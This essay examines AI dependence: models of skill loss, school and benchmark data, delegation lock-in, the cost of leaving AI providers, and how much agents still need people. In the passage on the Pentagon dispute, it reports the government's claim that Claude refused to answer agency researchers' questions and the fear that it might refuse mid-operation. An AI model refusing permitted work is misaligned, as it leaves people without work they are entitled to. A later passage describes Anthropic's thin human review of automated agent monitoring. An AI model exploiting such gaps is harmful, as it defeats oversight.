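In this model, lasting skill loss depends on delegation staying available. If the AI returns while a person's skill is still below *K*, she has a reason to start delegating again, and her recovery can stall. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies this situation, in which people can stop using AI and later return to it. In his model, people copy others who seem to be doing better. Without AI, an expert's work is worth 1 and anyone else's is worth their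 current skill. AI-assisted work is worth *b*.

A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, they return to unaided work only if *b* falls much further, to below 0.32 in Lambiotte's standard case. Between 0.32 and 1, they keep using AI even though they would all earn more as experts. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, earns little, and usually goes back to it before she has relearned enough for anyone to copy her.

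The lower value depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. Doubling the speed of relearning raises it from 0.32 to 0.49, so people can recover from reliance while AI is still fairly useful. Faster forgetting makes it easier for a population to tip into reliance. An employer worried about dependence therefore has a reason to spend money on retraining as well as on slowing skill loss.

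Even a temporary advantage can lock people in. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, where people also occasionally switch at random, *b* rises from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and then drops back to 0.6. If the high value lasts longer than about 16 time units, or about four months if people reconsider their use once a week, most people keep using AI afterwards. These numbers depend on the settings chosen for the simulation and are not a forecast of any real price war.

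Evidence on people is still missing. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built another model with tipping points in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, and they call irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis". Park and colleagues cite the Turkish students who received hints from AI as early support, saying that they recovered fully. But the hints had prevented most of the loss, so the students had little to recover from.

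### School scores and benchmark scores

In a larger test, Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to 102 average scores from PISA, the OECD's maths tests for 15-year-olds. The scores came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and they used each country's rate of internet adoption as its level of delegation. The equation, which has three parameters, accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

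Internet adoption is a poor stand-in for delegation. Students use the internet to study, play and talk to friends, and almost all of these scores date from before students had chatbots. Park and colleagues acknowledge that much else changed in schools over those twenty years. They also took delegation from outside data instead of using their second equation, so the fit can't show whether falling skill leads people to delegate more, which is the half of the loop that produces two stable states.

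The high percentage is also less impressive than it looks, because average scores differ far more between countries than within one country over time. A model that starts each country at the right level will therefore fit well whatever it assumes about technology. Park and colleagues don't say where their starting levels came from. They prefer their equation to simpler curves because it has fewer parameters, and they compare the models using BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). Their equation scores 521, against 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential decay. Counting the 15 starting levels as parameters would raise its score by about 69, to 590, and put it last.

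More recent results don't settle the matter. The OECD average in maths fell another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463, according to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that by then 46% of students in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who didn't use chatbots for schoolwork generally did better in science than those who did. But among students who used AI to learn, moderate users scored slightly higher than those who used it rarely, which would be unexpected if each increase in delegation reduced skill. These are correlations, and better students may use AI differently.

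Park and colleagues also try to measure *K* for real AI systems by dividing a model's score on four tests by the score of human experts. The tests cover general knowledge, short programming exercises, medical licensing and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57 and GPT-4 averages 0.86, so on this measure AI crossed the threshold in March 2023. GPT-4's bar exam result is disputed, and adjusting for this would lower its average to 0.83, but all later models in the comparison are at 0.94 or above.

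Exam scores are a poor measure of how much of a job someone can hand over. A programmer, for example, also has to find out what a client wants, which short exercises don't test. No one can check the prediction against events since 2023 either, because the simulation's time steps have no fixed length, and a collapse over 200 steps might take four years or 200 years.

### Simulated practice and simulated failures

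Park and colleagues used the same simulation to test two ways of preserving skill, with *K* at 0.9. In one, people had to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. In the other, the AI sometimes failed, and everyone had to work without it until it came back.

| Tasks done without AI | Final skill | Time steps when AI fails | Final skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 | 0% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 5% | 0.16 |
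| 20% | 0.31 | 12% | 0.21 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 25% | 0.35 |

These figures are model output, and nobody has tested either policy on people in this way. The headline result is that 20% mandatory practice preserves 92% more skill, which means people end with a skill level of 0.31 instead of 0.16. Since they began at 0.8, they have still lost more than half their skill. Park and colleagues say in their introduction that a 20% rule would preserve most human capability, but in their simulation it takes 40% mandatory practice to keep even half of full skill.

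Skill falls even lower under the printed equations. If people delegate the other 80% of their tasks, skill ends up below 0.01 because learning at 0.05 × 0.2 can't keep up with forgetting at 0.03 × 0.8. In the simulation, some people delegate less than that, and the scope setting probably helps as well. Because the two versions give such different results, an employer can't use the model to judge whether one day a week without AI is enough. The model shows only that more practice preserves more skill, which is built into the first equation.

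The benefit of failures likewise comes from the practice they force on people. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a model of a firm and its workers, includes a limit that Park and colleagues leave out. Workers in the model also learn from watching AI do the job well, so they learn little from an AI that never works. If the AI never fails, they get little practice at coping alone. As failures become rarer, the firm has to keep workers more involved to maintain their skill. Planned drills could give workers the same practice without an outage in the middle of urgent work.

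### How sensible choices lock a group in

Park and colleagues' model represents social pressure as a single number, *δ*, and does not explain why people follow one another. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to offer a reason. Checking an AI's work takes effort from the person who does it, while much of the benefit goes to everyone who later relies on that work.

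Hila distinguishes five strategies:

- **Reflective augmentation:** the person argues with the AI's output and accepts only conclusions she has worked through herself.
- **Collaborative synthesis:** she and the AI develop the work together over several rounds.
- **Supervisory verification:** the AI produces the work, and she checks it before using it.
- **Selective offloading:** she checks when mistakes would be costly and delegates freely when they wouldn't.
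- **Instrumental delegation:** she accepts what the AI produces with little or no checking, unless an error is obvious.

People move between these strategies as their trust in the AI changes, as they notice errors, and as checking gets easier or harder. Someone who mainly wants to get a lot done tends to shift gradually towards instrumental delegation, because fluent output hides the mistakes that might have made her more careful.

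Hila then treats the choice between checking and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programmers share a codebase. Each does best by delegating while the other checks, since she works fast and the code stays mostly sound. The second-best outcome is that both check, and the third is that both delegate. The worst is to check alone, which is slow and leaves her with the other's errors. Each programmer therefore gains by delegating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both checked than if both delegated.

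With more people, habit and compatibility add to the pressure. Hila adapts a formula from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how inferior technologies can stay dominant:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *U* is what a person gets from a way of working that *n* people share, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the gain from each additional person who works the same way. Hila assumes that once delegation is common enough, *P* falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can still spot them. Skill loss is therefore a shared harm in the game.

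An invented example shows how the trap forms. Suppose there are 100 programmers and *r* is 0.02. Checked work always has a quality of 8 and takes 4 units of effort. Delegated work takes 2 units, and its quality falls from 8 when hardly anyone delegates to 3 when everyone does.

| Situation | What one programmer gets |
|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 8/4 + 2.00 = 4.00 |
| She is the first to delegate | 8/2 + 0.02 = 4.02 |
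| Everyone delegates | 3/2 + 2.00 = 3.50 |
| She alone goes back to checking | 8/4 + 0.02 = 2.02 |

The first programmer to delegate gains slightly, and others have reason to follow. When all of them delegate, each is worse off than at the start, but if only one goes back to checking, that programmer's payoff drops to 2.02. Hila calls this outcome delegation lock-in. He considers two other outcomes plausible as well. In one, a lasting minority keeps checking because they care about understanding or accuracy, which keeps the whole group from giving it up. In the other, institutions change the payoffs with audits, penalties and rules on disclosing how people used AI.

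Small groups may be able to avoid lock-in by talking. Hila models disclosure within a team as a coordination game in which members do best when they all follow the same rule, and the best rule is to be open about AI use. A team that agrees on openness has no reason to abandon it, though a team that has settled into secrecy may also stay there.

Hila ranks the payoffs without measuring them and doesn't test the argument with data or a simulation. Whether a real workplace is a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on who bears the consequences of mistakes. If a company counts merged pull requests and spreads the repair work across the team, each programmer probably benefits from delegating without checking. If each programmer has to fix the faults in whatever she submitted, checking may be in her own interest, in which case there is no dilemma.

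## What makes leaving costly even for the skilled

Regular practice can keep a programmer's skill intact, but she may still face large losses if she stops using AI. Her competitors may work faster with it, her employer may insist on it, and the code she looks after may have grown too large for anyone to maintain by hand.

Some of them arise only if she gives up AI altogether, while others arise even if she just changes provider.

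| What makes leaving costly | Who pays | How the cost changes over time | Does changing provider avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep using AI | The firm or freelancer who stops | Grows as more rivals adopt AI and prices fall | Yes, if the new AI is about as good |
| The employer requires AI | The worker | Jumps when the rule arrives, then grows if other employers copy it | Yes, unless the rule names a product |
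| Only an AI can maintain the work fast enough | The firm that owns the work, and its staff on call | Grows with every change that nobody studies | Mostly |
| Data and workflows fit one provider | The customer, and its heaviest users most of all | Grows with use | No |
| Colleagues, trainees and teachers disappear | Firms that hire later, and newcomers to the trade | Small for years, then large as people retire | Yes |

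### How each cost builds up

Competition can make a skilled person's work unprofitable even if the work is as good as before. Suppose a programmer costs her firm 6,000 a month and her AI agent costs another 200. She completes 20 tasks a month with the agent and 12 without it, so each task costs the firm 310 with the agent and 500 without. If customers pay 550 a task, the firm makes money even without the agent. If rivals adopt agents and the price falls to 350, the firm would lose 150 on each task she did without one, or 1,800 a month. The price may stay higher where customers can't easily compare suppliers, or where AI saves less time than in this example.

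Firms might all prefer that none of them used AI, yet none would stop first. Hila draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained such behaviour with thresholds. Each person acts once enough others have, as when guests at a party wait for someone else to start dancing. A firm might be willing to give up AI if half its rivals did, but it could wait indefinitely if those rivals are waiting too.

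Managers can change a worker's options in a day by making a rule about AI, and staff then have to change how they work. Some employers require staff to use AI, but in March 2026 the US Defense Department ordered staff to give up Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One official quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

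People can also lose track of how the work they produce with AI functions. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 lines of code a week that nobody studies, and an engineer needs an hour to understand 200 lines. Each week then adds 10 hours to the reading the firm would have to do to maintain the code without AI. After a year the backlog is 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work for one engineer. She has the skill to do it, but a bank whose payments have failed can't wait 13 weeks. Researchers at Singapore Management University warned in April 2026 that AI-written code can bring long-term maintenance costs, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. Higher costs alone don't show that people can't do the maintenance. Another company's agent can usually read the same code, so the backlog makes a firm dependent on AI in general more than on one provider.

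Workflows can tie even skilled users to a single provider. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, says that swapping one model for another is simple. Rebuilding what people have attached to the model and learning how the new one fails takes longer, and the people who have customised a system most have the most to relearn. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

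Over time, people may also choose work to suit the tool. Hila cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their goals to fit the means they have. Some developers in METR's study reported something similar, saying that once they had AI agents, they attempted different kinds of tasks that suited the agents' strengths. A developer who has worked with agents this way for two years may have promised clients work that she would never have taken on without them.

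Finally, a skilled person needs other skilled people to check her work, cover for her and train her successor. Suppose a firm has 20 engineers who can run a critical system by hand, needs 12 of them for round-the-clock cover, loses 2 a year to retirement and trains nobody. In the fifth year the number drops to 10 and the firm can no longer run the system by hand, although each remaining engineer is as good as before. If other firms have also stopped training people, the remaining experts will have to teach beginners while doing the work.

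### What happened when people lost access

The developers in METR's study had a median of ten years' experience, so probably few of them lacked the skill to work by hand. Yet a growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

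The measured time savings were much smaller than this reluctance suggests. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. The tasks that developers held back probably lower the estimated savings, but developers may also find working by hand tedious even when it takes no longer. That would make giving up AI harder for them in a way that a measure of output would miss.

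A ban in Italy gave researchers an early chance to study people who lost an AI tool involuntarily. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks.

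A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers and found different effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The initial halving is therefore not a reliable measure of dependence. ChatGPT was also only four months old then, and few people had built their work around it.

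Outages are another source of evidence, though they usually last only hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that stock trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down. This suggests that some investors traded less without it, but they could wait for it to come back, so the drop doesn't show what people would do if the service never returned.

The Cursor dispute came closer to a permanent loss, but only of one provider. OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, about eleven weeks, and said it would supply no new models in the meantime. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. They could also have switched to another company's model in Cursor. The cutoff never took effect,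 so the episode doesn't show how much work they would have lost.

The US Defense Department lost Anthropic as a provider. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted no such limits. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that when talks failed, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. On 3 March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred contractors from using its products in their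 work for the department.

Air Force Times described what leaving involved for the people who used Claude:

- Staff went back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks that Claude had done, such as searching large datasets.
- Developers faced losing the agents they had built to sift through data.
- Palantir had to find another model for Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and rebuild parts of the software.
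- The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

The deadline was the end of August. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department of Defense was still moving its classified work. The department eventually confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude for research and intelligence the week before, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

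Technical difficulty was only one cause of the delay. Some staff put off replacing Claude because they preferred it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was betting that the two sides would settle. The department was also using Claude in operations against Iran, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. The case therefore shows that a large organisation can take about eight months to leave a provider after deciding to, but not how quickly it could have left if everyone had wanted to. It also doesn't show whether the department could do without AI, because within hours of the blacklisting OpenAI signed a deal to supply the classified networks.

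Contractors had no say in the dispute but still had to assess how much they relied on Anthropic and begin winding down that reliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case. If Anthropic does win, a contractor that has rebuilt its systems around another model may find that it didn't need to.

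### Exit and voice

When a product or an organisation gets worse, people can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A complaint has more force when the person making it could leave, because an organisation that ignores her may lose her.

Suppose an update to a coding agent adds 20 hours of corrections a month to a team's work, and moving to another provider would take 240 hours. Leaving is worth it only if the team expects the fault to last more than a year. A provider that knows this can put off the repair for months with little risk of losing the team. If moving took only 40 hours, the team could credibly threaten to leave over any fault likely to last more than two months. The provider would then have a reason to fix the fault, so the team might never have to leave.

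Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the provider then hears fewer complaints from those who remain. Nigeria's railway, one of his examples, was under little pressure to improve because dissatisfied customers could send their goods by lorry. Something similar could happen with AI if large firms negotiated special terms or built their own systems, leaving only small customers to complain.

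Companies that build tools on AI models have both exit and voice, meaning they can switch model providers and press them for changes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, Cursor's chief executive said on the launch broadcast that Cursor would make it the default model in place of Claude. The Information took this as a sign that such companies had gained influence over model providers. A programmer who switches models alone has far less effect than a tool company that changes the default for all its users.

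OpenAI's later reversal over Cursor may be another example. OpenAI gave no reason, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guess that the company did not want to give up such a popular tool while trying to raise revenue before a stock market listing. If so, Cursor's popularity protected the programmers who used it, even though none of them took part in the talks.

A customer who can switch AI providers can credibly threaten to leave the current one. But if every provider raised its prices or adopted the same restriction, only customers who could manage without AI could make that threat. A firm that keeps a second supplier is protected against one company's decisions, but if nobody there can do the work by hand, it is still exposed to changes across the whole industry.

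### Keeping a way out, and what it costs

Portability rules make it easier to change provider. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided. This right doesn't generally cover what a system has inferred about them, which may be much of what makes its memory useful. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move and bans switching charges from January 2027. But providers have to build export tools and may pass on the expense, and a shared format may not support the newest features.

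Even when such rules work well, they can't transfer what staff have learned about a model's mistakes, and a new system may still need security approval. They also help customers who want to leave a provider more than those whose provider wants to drop them, so a right to export data would not have kept OpenAI's models in Cursor. Firms can make switching easier without waiting for a law by storing their prompts, instructions and tests in ordinary files that any system can read.

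A second supplier makes it easier to use those files elsewhere at short notice. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Keeping several suppliers means paying for more contracts and security reviews, and testing important workflows on each model. The backup model may also be worse. One contractor told Air Force Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

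The Department of War had also worried about relying on one provider. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. An appeals court found the concern reasonable, although another court had ruled in a parallel case that the government's actions were unlawful. A second model could take over after a refusal, but only if staff had already connected it and knew how to use it.

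Several suppliers can fail on the same morning, as three did in September 2026. An organisation can guard against this by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. No provider can withdraw a copy the organisation already holds. However, the organisation must buy or rent the hardware, maintain the system and usually accept a weaker model than the best commercial ones.

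If an organisation needs to be able to work with no AI at all, it has to keep enough people who can. Suppose programmers work at 60% of their usual speed without an agent and spend a tenth of their time working that way to stay in practice. The firm's output falls by 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. It can lose less output by deciding in advance which work must continue and keeping only the people who do that work in practice.

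Hospitals already keep paper forms and backup copies of records in case their computer systems fail, and some rehearse working from them, but having a plan is not enough. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 reports of safety incidents from periods when electronic health records were unavailable. In 46% of them, staff had not followed a fallback procedure or had none to follow. The sample includes only failures that led to a report, so it can't show how often the procedures work, but it does show why hospitals need to rehearse them.

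An AI shutdown drill would work the same way. Managers would turn the systems off for a day, keep the essential work going and record what staff couldn't do. They would also need to count the tasks that people put off until the AI was back on, or the organisation would look less dependent than it is. A drill reduces output for the day and can cause errors, so a hospital would probably start with one department and keep the system ready to switch back on.

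### When an old skill isn't worth keeping

A firm can waste effort by preserving skills it no longer needs. Margondai and colleagues point out that Plato objected to writing because people would stop using their memories, yet few people now believe literacy has made anyone less able to think. A company that made its engineers practise every task AI had taken over could spend years preparing for a shutdown that never came.

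In the 4% example, the firm gives up 10 days' output over 250 working days to manual practice. If practice lets it do 60% of its normal work during an outage instead of none, it needs about 17 days of outages a year to recover that output. Few software firms lose AI for that long, and many can catch up on the work afterwards, so a second supplier will often be a better choice for them. A hospital may reasonably decide otherwise, because a patient who needs treatment today can't wait for the system to return.

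Practice also helps on days when the AI is working, which this sum leaves out. Margondai and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards specifying what AI should do, checking its output and overseeing it. A programmer who practises debugging by hand, for example, gets better at checking her agent's changes.

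## What AI agents still need from people

A programmer who keeps up her debugging can check her agent's changes, but this protects her job only while somebody needs them checked. Agents are getting better at working without her, which is easy to confuse with being able to work without anyone. An agent can be independent in three respects:

- **On a task**, if it finishes the work without help.
- **Of a particular worker**, if someone else could give whatever help it needs.
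- **Of people altogether**, if it could keep running with nobody to power, repair, pay for or permit it.

Suppose the programmer's agent fixes nine out of ten bugs alone, and any of her colleagues could help with the rest. The agent's output would hardly change if she left, but it would still stop as soon as its data centre lost power.

### How long a task agents can finish alone

The removal test can also be applied to agents, by taking the person away and seeing how much the agent can still do. METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of this. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each agent that relates task length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This length is the time a person would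 need, and the agent may finish much sooner.

In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It later estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can hand over two days' work and forget about it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model's horizon at 80% success as about 4 hours. If *t* is the length of a task in hours, a simple curve that passes through both points is

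*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *t*/16)

| Time the task would take a person | Agent's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |

The curve is only an illustration, since METR's 16 hours is a lower bound. But it shows why an employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would still want a person to check any task longer than about ten minutes.

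The horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 16 hours could mean anywhere from 7 to 37. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, multiplying the horizon by the same amount may not always take the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

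A bigger problem is that most of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updated METR's measurements. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Progress on checkable work was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct.

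### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have the best models and strong reasons to automate their own research, so their staff are likely to be among the first people agents no longer need. Most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, however, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. If every intervention was necessary, more than half of those tasks would have failed without people. The actual share would probably have been smaller, because researchers may also step in to save time or because they have changed their minds about what they want.

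OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that the share of 4-to-8-hour tasks agents completed successfully on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. For 2-to-4-hour tasks, it rose from 23% to 46%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

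These results are well below what METR's horizons suggest. Naam calculates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure allows for some tasks being ambiguous or impossible. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers. Someone who knows the code well might be up to ten times faster, so a "4-hour" METR task could be a much smaller job for a company's own staff. Real work also involves vague instructions and half-documented systems, which tests tend to leave out.

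Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic used, which came from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no person involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and reached AL5 in none of the work measured.

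Anthropic's figures depend on ratings by its own model. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of Claude's participation. Even accurate ratings would show only how Claude took part, not whether its work was good.

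When thousands of agents run at once, people have little time to supervise each one. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of them reached a person. The researchers who set the agents to work presumably looked at many more, but Anthropic's figures don't include that number. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company. An agent that still needs a person's approval may therefore spend much of its time waiting for it.

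An outside check broadly supports the picture of AI as a helper. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through people working with AI, and that fully autonomous work would probably matter more soon. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

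### Needing someone, but nobody in particular

Even when an agent needs a person, it may not matter much which one. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting them, and one team stopped holding the sessions. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, but the researchers no longer needed those colleagues to troubleshoot experiments.

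OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up colleagues in a survey than in practice.

A worker is harder to replace if she knows something that isn't written down, such as why a client rejected an earlier design. But each time she explains the client's reasons to an agent that keeps a record, she makes it easier for a colleague to take over.

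### What the person adds to the pair

An agent that can work alone may still do better with a person's help. The value of that help depends on how often the person corrects the agent's mistakes and how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of an agent's errors but also wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. If the agent is right 80% of the time, she rescues 10 answers in 100 and spoils 4, so the pair gets 86 right. If the agent improves to 95%, she rescues 2.5 and spoils nearly 5, and the pair gets about 93, which is worse than the agent alone. With *c* as the share of errors she catches and *w* as the share of correct answers she spoils, she stops being useful when the agent's accuracy passes

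*c* / (*c* + *w*)

Here the limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. If she loses skill and catches only a fifth of the errors, it drops to 80%. Losing skill can therefore make her help worthless sooner, even if the agent doesn't improve.

Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Margondai and colleagues summarise. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the stronger partner alone, pairs gained 0.46 when that partner was the person and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. Most of the experiments used simple classification systems from before today's language models, and their results varied widely, so these averages are now mainly of historical interest.

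In two newer trials, doctors working with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial on treatment decisions, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the same level as GPT-4 alone.

Comparisons like these tend to understate the human contribution, because somebody had already done part of the work by writing complete descriptions of the doctors' cases. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested what happens when members of the public have to describe a medical problem themselves. Given the full written scenario, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who read the same scenarios and then consulted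 the models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people without AI. They often left out details that the models needed. A real patient might do this too, but the AI would still need her, because nobody else knows how she feels.

A better agent can make human checking unnecessary, but it still can't determine what a client wants without asking. A company might choose to let it guess instead.

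#### How chess engines outgrew human help

Chess shows how the value of human help can rise and then disappear. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov's advantage had come partly from calculating better, and now each player had a machine to do that.

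In 2005 an online chess tournament let entrants team up with any people or computers they liked. The winners were two amateurs with three ordinary computers, who beat grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov later argued in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the amateurs' method had mattered more than their strength at chess. They were good at directing the computers to examine the right positions and at deciding what to do when the computers gave conflicting results. Human help still improved a computer's play at that point, but it no longer had to come from a grandmaster.

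Then engines improved until even this help added little. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. Today a player who overrules a top engine will usually make a worse move. In correspondence chess, which allows engines, nearly all games between the best players end in draws, so people have few chances left to affect the result.

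Chess engines still depend on people for everything except choosing moves. Volunteers develop Stockfish and lend their computers to test each change. Even an engine that no human can beat or help choose moves would stop running if its users turned off their machines. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so human help may keep its value for longer in work where people disagree about what counts as success.

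### Chips, power, repair, money and legal standing

An agent that never needed help with its work would still depend on a long chain of suppliers.

| What an agent needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Chips | Companies such as Nvidia design them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds |
| Power | Utilities, fuel suppliers and grid operators, or plants that data-centre companies run themselves |
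| Repair | Technicians who replace failed chips, cables and cooling equipment |
| Money | The provider, out of customers' payments and investors' funds |
| Legal standing | Legislatures and courts, which have so far reserved it for the people and companies behind an agent |
| Permission to run | The provider, the owner of the computers, the employer that deploys the agent, and governments |

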